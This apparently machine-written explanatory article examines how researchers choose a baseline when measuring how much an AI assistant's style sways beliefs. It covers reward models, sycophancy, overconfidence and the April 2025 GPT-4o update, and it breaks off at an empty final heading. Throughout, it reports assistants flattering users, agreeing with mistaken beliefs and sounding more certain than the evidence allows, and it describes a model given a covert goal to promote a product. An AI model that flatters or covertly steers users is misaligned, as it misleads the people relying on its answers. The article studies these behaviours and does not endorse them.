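# Treating an AI assistant's default style as a neutral presentation

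## What is a baseline presentation, and what could make one neutral?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer people in conversation. Its answers can change what those people believe, partly through the facts and reasons they contain and partly through how they present them, for instance with a confident tone or a compliment to the person who asked. To separate these influences, researchers compare an answer with a baseline presentation, a reference version that makes the same claims in a different manner. Readers of such studies usually take the baseline to be neutral, but "neutral" has several meanings, and a text can be neutral in one sense and far from neutral in the others.

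### One set of facts, two replies

Consider an invented example. A user has slept badly for a month and asks an assistant whether a supplement called Lunarel helps with sleep. Suppose that everything known about Lunarel comes down to three claims:

- In a trial with 120 adults, people who took Lunarel fell asleep on average 12 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo.
- Two smaller trials found no difference.
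- About one person in ten who takes it feels groggy the next morning.

The assistant might answer warmly:

> "Great question, and good for you for taking your sleep seriously! The news on Lunarel is really encouraging: in a trial with 120 adults, people who took it fell asleep a full 12 minutes sooner on average than people on a placebo. Two smaller trials didn't find a difference, and about one person in ten feels a little groggy the next morning, but you've clearly done your homework, so you're in a great position to give it a go!"

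Or it might answer plainly:

> "In one trial with 120 adults, people who took Lunarel fell asleep on average 12 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. Two smaller trials found no difference. About one person in ten who takes it feels groggy the next morning."

Both replies contain all three claims. A message's content is the claims, evidence and reasons it conveys. Its presentation is how it conveys them: tone, confidence, length, hedging (words such as "may" or "probably" that mark doubt), order, formatting, warmth and praise. An assistant's default style is the presentation it uses when nobody instructs it to use a particular one. Suppose the warm reply is in this assistant's default style.

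### Compared with what?

Now suppose that researchers divide readers into groups at random and ask each reader to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely Lunarel is to work. Readers who see no reply give it 45 on average, readers of the plain reply 52, and readers of the warm reply 66. How far did the warm reply sway people? Set against no reply at all, it raised belief by 21 points. Set against the plain reply, it raised belief by 14, and since the claims are the same in both, those 14 points come from presentation. Had the researchers used a still more gushing reply as their reference, one that left readers at 75, the warm reply would appear to lower belief by 9. In symbols, the effect of a message *m* is

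effect of *m* relative to *b* = (average belief after *m*) − (average belief after *b*),

and until somebody chooses *b* the expression has no value. "This message swayed the reader" is always short for a comparison with some other message, or with silence.

The choice of baseline matters outside AI too. As Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the same new drug can look good against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. The choice also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that lead people to harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, but Tappin could find no explanation in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to.

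Studies choose very different reference points. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation, which gives the combined effect of content and presentation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that comes close to the Lunarel case. Participants weighed two fictitious supplements, for example a fast-acting sleep aid with a risk of morning grogginess and a slower one with less risk. Some discussed the choice with a model that had a covert goal of promoting one option. The control group instead turned over information cards, which the researchers had also selected to favour one option. In one condition, the model had the covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics, and its participants were less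 likely than the card readers to grow firmer in a view they already leaned towards. This shows that the model strengthened such views less than a one-sided set of cards did. It does not show that talking to the model weakens convictions, or how the model would have compared with a balanced set.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The reason for holding the content fixed comes from ethics. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds concealment, describing manipulation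 as changing people's beliefs or behaviour "without their full awareness or consent".

The 120-person trial gives a user a reason to buy Lunarel, though perhaps a weak one, but the assistant's praise for their homework does not, because it has no bearing on whether the supplement works. Comparing replies with identical content can show when something like praise is influencing purchases. Both groups of readers had the same reasons to buy, so those reasons alone cannot explain a 14-point gap. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applied a related idea to training, with a goal that counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal routes.

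The 14 points are not necessarily manipulation, a term philosophers have not agreed how to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and describes problems with each. Nagging can be manipulative without being hidden, and a charm offensive can be manipulative without tricking anyone. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body move people by feeling, yet they do not seem manipulative. Many of these accounts also require intent, and it may be that nobody behind a default style meant to sell Lunarel. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by defining manipulation by an output's likely effect on its reader. But they concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health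 benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

A simpler concept, slant, is enough for measurement. Slant is the part of a presentation's effect on a reader's beliefs that the content does not warrant. Measuring it requires some view of how much belief the content warrants, but does not require a theory of autonomy or anyone to blame.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

The most convenient baseline is whatever the assistant writes by default, which depends on how developers train it. They first train a base model to predict text across a vast collection of writing. The base model continues documents and has not yet learned to act as an assistant; given the Lunarel question, it might add more questions from the same imaginary forum. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts and replies so that it answers as an assistant. In preference training, they then push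 its replies towards the kind that raters, or a model of raters, prefer. These later stages shape style as well as competence, so an assistant already has a style before any user types anything.

With that in view, there are at least four things people can mean when they describe a baseline as neutral.

**It is unsteered.** Nobody added an instruction, or intervened inside the model, to change its manner. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a baseline of this kind. Naveed and Fain gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, several personalities through written instructions and left one version without any. On a benchmark that checks whether a model's answer matches an opinion the user has just expressed, the uninstructed version agreed with the user 71.7% of the time. A version told to put accuracy before agreement did so 54.8% of the time, and a version told to put agreement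 first did so 89.5% of the time. The uninstructed version was therefore almost midway between the two. Agreement is not always an error, and the "objective" instructions are also a form of steering, so 54.8% should not be taken as the correct rate. Still, these figures make it hard to treat the uninstructed model as a zero point.

**It is typical of how people write.** The default style does poorly by this standard, even in its grammar. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models with human writers across several kinds of text, from academic prose to spoken conversation. The models consistently chose longer words and, with few exceptions, used more nominalizations ("the improvement of sleep" where a person might write "sleep improved"). An earlier comparison, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), found that a base model came closest to human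 style overall. The standard is also hard to apply because people write in many different ways. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) plotted the linguistic form of answers to the same prompts. The answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, clustered tightly, while the human answers scattered widely around them. A pharmacist's leaflet, a friend's text message and a shop's product page are all typical human writing about a supplement, and the product page may be the most slanted of the three.

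**It is calibrated.** Its confidence and emphasis match the evidence, so claims that sound 70% certain are true about 70% of the time. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested something close to this. They measured the probability a model internally assigned to its answer, showed people the model's explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. People overestimated accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers had the model word its explanation to fit its internal probability, the gap between that probability and people's estimates shrank. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

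**It is free of slant.** It moves beliefs no further than the content warrants. This depends on how readers respond, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of framing shows how a calibrated presentation can still be slanted. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are accurate and equally certain, and the surgeon has to mention one of them first. A reply about Lunarel could likewise be calibrated and still sway the reader by reporting that nine people in ten wake up clear-headed. Conversely, if readers habitually give an assistant too much credit, as those studied by Steyvers and colleagues did, a reply might have to sound *less* sure than the evidence allows to leave them with accurate beliefs.

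By these four tests, the warm reply is unsteered, because the example stipulates that nobody asked for it. It is not very typical, since few pharmacists congratulate a customer on the question. It is badly calibrated, because one positive trial and two that found nothing do not justify "really encouraging", and it mentions the two failures in the same sentence as a mild side effect. If a careful statistician given only the three claims would put the chance that Lunarel works at 50, the warm reply is also slanted, because it left its readers at 66. Being unsteered did not prevent these faults. The plain reply may exist only because somebody told the assistant to report findings without praise or verdict. That would make it steered, but it is better calibrated and less slanted, leaving readers at 52.

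Telling the assistant to be neutral doesn't guarantee a neutral presentation either, because the researcher has to decide what to ask for. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the "neutral AI" remains impartial and offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. That is sensible for a study of how people respond to affirmation, but whether it would be neutral for Lunarel would depend on the facts. If five large trials had found that the supplement does nothing, a reply that gave both sides equal room would be misleading.

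### Where content and presentation run together

All these comparisons assume that one can change the presentation without changing the content, which is only roughly possible. Hedging is the clearest example. It is part of presentation, but "Lunarel may help" and "Lunarel helps" give the reader different information, so a researcher who deletes every "may" to make the tone uniform also changes the content. The warm reply adds content through its tone, because "really encouraging" is also a judgement on the evidence and comes close to being a fourth claim.

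The choice of which facts to mention is a matter of both content and presentation. If the plain reply left out the sentence about the two smaller trials, every remaining word would be true and soberly put, but the reader would come away with a better opinion of Lunarel than the evidence supports. Assistants do select facts in this way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a range of decisions, then let some of them consult a chatbot. The ordinary version of the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. An experiment that fixed the list of arguments in advance and varied only the tone would miss this. Even so, the chatbot on average moved people away from their first leaning, which the researchers attribute to the useful information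 that came with the one-sided selection.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) went furthest in separating content from manner. Its reference point is a "Baseline treatment", a different sense of "baseline" from the one used here, in which an AI tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believe. This lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to inform and not persuade lowered it by 11.6 points, and telling it to be brief lowered it by 13.8, neither detectably different from the full treatment. Telling it to persuade without facts or arguments lowered belief by only 3.8 points. Content evidently accounted for most of the effect in these conversations. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed a moderate effect of manner. Some conditions also changed content and manner together.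 The brief replies were half as long and contained about a third fewer factual claims, while the replies without facts contained far more stories and metaphors.

Rewriting an existing text gives tighter control, but it can mean discarding many of the rewrites. Li and colleagues wanted answers that kept a human author's meaning and changed only the linguistic form, which they define as "mostly independent of semantics". They had a chat model rewrite 1,000 human answers to general questions, then discarded every rewrite whose predictability, given the question, differed too much from the original's, which left 407.

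## How does training give an assistant its default style?

An assistant gets most of its default style from supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both stages for ChatGPT. In fine-tuning, the model learns from "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well.

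In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. If those replies open with a compliment, the model's will too, and if an older assistant wrote them, the new one picks up its style. Preference training then makes some styles more likely than others. Theory explains the effect of preference training better, although supervised fine-tuning may contribute more to the finished style.

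### From raters' choices to a reward

Suppose a developer shows raters the warm and the plain reply about Lunarel and asks which is better. The raters simply choose, without having to say whether the tone or the clarity decided it. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

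probability that raters prefer *y* to *y′* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)))

Raters should choose each of two replies with equal scores half the time. If one reply scores one unit higher than the other, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores two units higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. If raters tend to choose flattering replies, for whatever reason, flattering replies earn more reward.

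Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons for this preference. A rater may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's misconception and so think the agreeing reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

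### From a reward to a changed model

A model trained only to raise its score can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore also penalise distance from the starting point. Call a model's probabilities for all possible replies its policy, π. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the starting policy π_base. The number β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use as their starting point:

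π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) × e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(β)

*Z*(β) is the average of e^(β*r*) over the base policy's replies, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this formula, the trained model draws on the same replies as before, but each reply's probability grows or shrinks according to its reward. The "base" policy here is the model as it was before this stage of training, which is usually a fine-tuned assistant and not the raw base model.

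Their Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about style. Let *g* be any trait that one can measure in a reply, such as its word count, or a marker that is 1 if the reply flatters and 0 if it does not. Then

average *g* after training − average *g* before = Cov_base(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*(β)

The trait grows exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that among the starting policy's replies, those with more of the trait tend to have a larger reward weight e^(β*r*). For a yes-or-no trait, this means the average of e^(β*r*) is higher among replies that have the trait than among those that lack it. The trait can grow even if raters didn't want it or notice it. For example, if the most careful answers also tend to be long, rewarding care will make replies longer.

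Suppose that 20% of the starting model's replies flatter, that flattering replies score one unit more, and that reward is otherwise constant. At β = 1, a flattering reply has a weight of e, about 2.72, and any other reply has a weight of 1. After training, the share of flattering replies is 0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40%. At β = 2, the weight is 7.39 and the share is about 65%. The theorem gives the same answer for β = 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 = 0.275 and *Z* is 1.34, so the share rises by 0.275 / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points.

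One unit of reward corresponds to a fairly strong preference, with raters choosing the flattering reply 73% of the time. If they chose it only 60% of the time, the share of flattering replies would still reach 36% at β = 2 and about two thirds at β = 5. Strong optimisation can thus turn a mild preference among raters into a habit of the model. However, it cannot produce flattery if the starting model never flatters, because there are no flattering replies to reweight.

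The average reward does not always determine whether training makes a style more or less common. If plain replies all score 0, while nine in ten flattering replies score −1 and the rest score 3, flattering replies do worse on average. At β = 0.1 their share falls from 20% to 19%, but at β = 1 it rises to 37%, because the exponential gives the few high-scoring replies so much weight. A developer who checked only mean scores would wrongly predict a fall at β = 1.

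These results assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea on real reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentatively suggested wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average.

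Shapira and colleagues then had a fine-tuned model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement with the mistake more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others. They also propose a reward penalty that would cap sycophancy at the starting model's level.

### Which styles reward models favour

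Agreement is only one trait that can attract reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. To create pairs of replies that differed in one feature and little else, they had GPT-4o write a reply to each query and a language model rewrite it to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original because rewriting leaves traces that could affect a score.

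Four open reward models scored the pairs, and people judged 100 pairs per feature, with three judges for each pair. The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in over 60% of cases. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, compared with about half for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, the rate exceeded 50%. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's, so on average the models gave higher scores to what people mildly disliked. Some of the 39.4% must be noise, because three judges will not always agree.

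The average also combines features with very different results. The reward models chose the more structured reply 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models did not favor sycophantic replies more than people did. However, general-purpose assistants acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges may therefore get a more flattering default style than people would have chosen.

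Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the pattern to training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one of the two replies had a list, raters picked that reply 65.5% of the time. For jargon, they did so 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models turned into a strong one. Adding training examples in which the reply that exaggerates such a feature loses cut the models' overall rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favored sycophantic replies less than people did, and the added examples lowered that preference further.

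Reward models may even respond to the distinctive style of particular assistants. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores rise or fall as a reply looks more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

### Confidence

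Training usually makes an assistant more confident than its accuracy justifies. A base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy better, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a base model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, it could predict text better by shifting some probability to other answers. Pretraining should already have found such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell before answering which answers it is likely to give. In their experiments, base models that gave short answers were well calibrated. Models that had gone through instruction tuning with reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated,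 and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the size of the change by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the question in the usual chat format, with turns for a user and an assistant, added another 2.7 points to the error. The average error rose from about 6 points to 22. Models varied widely, with the error rising from 6 to 11 for the larger Llama 3.1 and from 6 to 42 for the smaller Gemma 3.

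The chat format matters partly because of who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in the assistant's turn instead of the user's, the models' confidence in it rose by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked the models for their confidence. So an assistant that has told a user that Lunarel works is likely to express more confidence in that claim than if the user had made it.

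Like preference training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make a model more overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examined this kind of training on mathematical problems, where a program can check the answer and raters' preferences play no part. The models were badly overconfident before the training and became more so during it. A reward for correctness alone does nothing to discourage false certainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar incentive in benchmarks. Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model with a 30% chance of being right does better to guess.

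Overconfidence is common in default styles because common rewards produce it, and developers could get a different default by choosing another reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small open models. Rewarding only correctness left them the most overconfident. The main example, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, was well calibrated after training with schemes based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome.

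### Length

Earlier work found that preference training lengthens replies. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested why longer replies win when GPT-4 acts as judge. Asking for detail raised the win rate and asking for brevity lowered it, but repeating the same reply three times made it lose more often, so they conclude that long replies win mainly because they contain more information. They also tested models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. These models won more comparisons than the untrained ones, but their advantage shrank when the rival reply was of similar length.

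Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and made three answers to each: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184), and a padded correct one (477). An older reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, did so less often when it was padded. They had overcorrected, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

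The choice of training method can matter even more. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared reinforcement-learning methods on a benchmark for variety in answers. DGRPO produced replies of about 23 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while DARLING produced replies of about 410 tokens and doubled the use of lists. Training therefore doesn't have to make replies longer, though it did for many assistants of the early 2020s, so anyone using a default style as a baseline needs to measure its length.

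### Hedging

The best evidence on hedging concerns reward models rather than finished assistants. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All five reward models reversed the last two, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer was hedged.

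By Theorem 1, such a reward should make hedges rarer, as long as hedged replies also score lower in the starting model's own output. Fein and colleagues did not test this by training assistants on these rewards and counting hedges before and after, so their work indicates the likely direction of the change but not its size. Fewer hedges would not necessarily make replies more definite overall, because the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague claims much more than people did. Rewards like these could lead an assistant to replace "I'm not sure whether Lunarel works" with "Lunarel supports healthy sleep", which sounds surer but commits the assistant to less.

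Post-training may not be responsible for every departure from human style. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with reference text on 24 stylistic features. On average, nearly 20 of the features differed by more than 10%, and the instruction-tuned models diverged at least as much as the base models. For example, all the models overused "However" at the start of a sentence. Ten per cent is a low threshold, and the count treats small and large differences alike, but the result is still a reason not to attribute every stylistic habit to raters.

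### Warmth and agreement

Some developers make their assistants warm on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers.

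On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest model did about as well as before, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

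Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length left an accuracy gap of 6.99 points. Warmth is the most likely cause of the gap, though the warm and cold examples may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

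The training examples were meant to change only the models' style, but the models' claims changed as well. This makes it harder to vary presentation while holding content fixed. A warm default and a plain alternative from the same developer may differ in their claims about Lunarel as well as their style.

The experiment does not show how warm or agreeable an ordinary default is. Open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage give some idea about agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) followed four such series and measured how far a user's stated stance shifted a model's answer towards that stance. Training after the base stage increased the shift in all four. The sharpest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, where DPO took the shift from 19 points to 42. These recipes produce behaviour like that of older assistants. Recent frontier models are less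 swayed by at least one form of pressure, a leading "right?" at the end of a question, possibly because their developers have added a training step that the open recipes lack.

Fein and colleagues found a matching weakness in reward models. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity fixed much of the bias against hedging, but the same approach could not reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

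### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, a change in training signals altered the default style of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25. By OpenAI's own account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later.

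OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update was meant to improve the model's "default personality" and had relied too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies.

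The reweighting formula shows how this could happen without anyone setting out to reward flattery. In the earlier example, the model flatters in 20% of its replies. If the primary reward takes off half a unit for flattery, training at β = 1 lowers that share to 13%. If a thumbs-up signal also adds 1.5 units for flattery, the net reward is one unit, and training raises the share to 40% instead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. OpenAI's explanation is also its own early assessment, not the result of an experiment that removed one change at a time.

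OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. That was weak reassurance, since a model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

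The default has kept changing since. In November 2025, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that its most-used model was "now warmer", and in June 2026 it retuned a successor, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*. The default can also change without a new product name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, so two studies that both compared a message with "GPT-4o's default" may have used different baselines.

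## What goes wrong when the baseline is already slanted?

If researchers had used the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 as their baseline, most other assistants would have looked blunt. The same error occurs on a smaller scale whenever the baseline is slanted, and its size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Subtracting the default's slant

In another invented example, several messages make the same claims about a supplement, and those claims warrant 60% confidence that it works. A plain version leaves readers 60% confident on average, so it has no slant. The assistant's default style leaves them 68% confident. A researcher wants to know how much the presentation of a third message, which leaves readers 70% confident, sways them.

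Write *B*(*m*) for readers' average confidence after message *m*, with *d* for the default and *n* for the neutral version. Then

*B*(*m*) − *B*(*d*) = [*B*(*m*) − *B*(*n*)] − [*B*(*d*) − *B*(*n*)]

The left side is the effect measured against the default. The first bracket is the effect measured against the neutral version, and the second is the default's slant. With these numbers, 2 = 10 − 8. The message sways readers by 10 points, but the measured effect is only 2 because the default already sways them by 8. A more restrained message that leaves readers at 62% scores −6 against the default, as if it had put readers off the supplement, although it leaves them slightly too confident.

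| Message | Readers' confidence | Effect against the default | Effect against the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 60% | −8 | 0 |
| Restrained message | 62% | −6 | +2 |
| Default style | 68% | 0 | +8 |
| Enthusiastic message | 70% | +2 | +10 |

A plain version can also be slanted. The plain reply about Lunarel left readers at 52 when the claims warranted 50, so using it as a baseline would understate every slant by 2 points. In general, the measured effect is the message's slant minus the baseline's slant.

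Recruiting more readers does not correct the error, because it is systematic rather than random. Suppose 1,000 people read each version and their answers typically vary by 25 points. The margin of error on a comparison between two versions is then about 2.2 points. Compared with the default, the enthusiastic message has an effect of 2 points, which is within that margin, so most researchers would report no detectable effect. Compared with the plain version, the same message has an effect of 10 points, well outside the margin. A study ten times the size would measure the difference from the default more precisely, but it still would not measure the difference from the plain version.

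### Which conclusions survive

A slanted baseline does not change the differences between messages. The enthusiastic message leaves readers 8 points more confident than the restrained one, no matter which baseline is subtracted from both. So a researcher who only wants to rank messages with the same content by how much they raise belief can use any baseline. When Akbulut and colleagues compare their model with and without manipulative instructions, the slant of their one-sided cards affects both results equally, so it cancels out.

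The messages must have the same content, though. If the enthusiastic message also described a new trial that justified 70% confidence, it would still rank highest but would have no slant.

Thresholds become unreliable when the baseline is slanted. A developer might decide to review any message whose presentation moves belief by more than 5 points. The enthusiastic message exceeds that threshold when measured against the plain version, but not when measured against the default. The default always scores zero against itself, so it would never be reviewed, however slanted it is. Ratios become unreliable too. The enthusiastic message has five times the effect of the restrained one when both are measured against the plain version, but against the default the two effects have opposite signs, so their ratio is meaningless.

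Measuring the size of a deviation but not its direction can reverse the ranking. The restrained message is 6 points from the default and the enthusiastic one is 2 points away, so the restrained message appears more slanted. Measured from the plain version, the restrained message is 2 points away and the enthusiastic one is 10.

Comparisons between models also fail if each model serves as its own baseline. Suppose model A leaves readers at 68% by default and at 70% when told to persuade, while model B leaves them at 61% and 67%. Model B appears three times as dangerous because its effect is 6 points rather than 2, but model A leaves readers further from the warranted 60% in both conditions. The same problem can make a model appear more dangerous after an update that improves it. If an update lowered model A's default from 68% to 64% and changed nothing else, its measured persuasive effect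 would triple from 2 points to 6.

A similar problem affects experiments that use a different baseline for each topic. Akbulut and colleagues found that the effects of manipulation differ between public policy, finance and health, but participants in each domain also read different baseline cards. Some of the difference could come from the cards being more persuasive on one topic than on another.

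### When the slant depends on the user

In the example so far, the default raises everyone's confidence by the same amount. A sycophantic default instead moves people towards what they already think. Suppose half the readers start out believing in the supplement and half doubt it, and the plain version brings both groups to 60% confidence. The sycophantic default leaves believers at 68% and doubters at 52%. Both versions average 60%, so a researcher who checked only averages would call the default neutral.

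Suppose the researcher uses this default as the baseline and tests the plain version against it. The plain version appears to lower believers' confidence by 8 points and raise doubters' by 8, as if it were written to argue against each group's view. A message that leaves all readers at 70% confidence appears to raise believers' confidence by 2 points and doubters' by 18. The message actually raises both groups' confidence by 10 points, but this baseline makes doubters look far easier to persuade.

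The average effect now also depends on who takes part. With equal numbers of believers and doubters, the message that leaves everyone at 70% has a measured effect of 10 points, which happens to be correct. If three quarters of the sample are believers, the default's average rises to 64% and the measured effect of the same message falls to 6 points. Two laboratories could test the same message against the same assistant and measure different effects only because they recruited different people. Reporting results separately for each starting opinion would expose the pattern, but researchers would need a better baseline to tell which group the default was misleading.

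Some techniques could remove the part of a slant that depends on the user and leave the rest. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave small open models puzzles with a known correct probability, then had a user disagree. In some versions the user was a reliable witness, so the disagreement was evidence, and in others the user merely applied pressure. Under pressure, a seven-billion-parameter model abandoned its answer 77% of the time. Yang and Yeung then reran the model on the same prompt without the pressure and copied part of its internal activity from that run into the original one. With this correction, the model resisted pressure and still responded to real evidence in essentially all of 300 test cases.

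Yang and Yeung acknowledge, however, that the quality of the correction depends on the quality of the reference, which is the model's answer without pressure. Even without pressure, the model's stated confidence missed the correct probability by 11 points on average, and the method does not fix that. They also had to write a version of each prompt without the pressure, which is easy when a user's wrong suggestion is a separate sentence and hard when the same words contain both evidence and pressure.

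### Path-specific objectives

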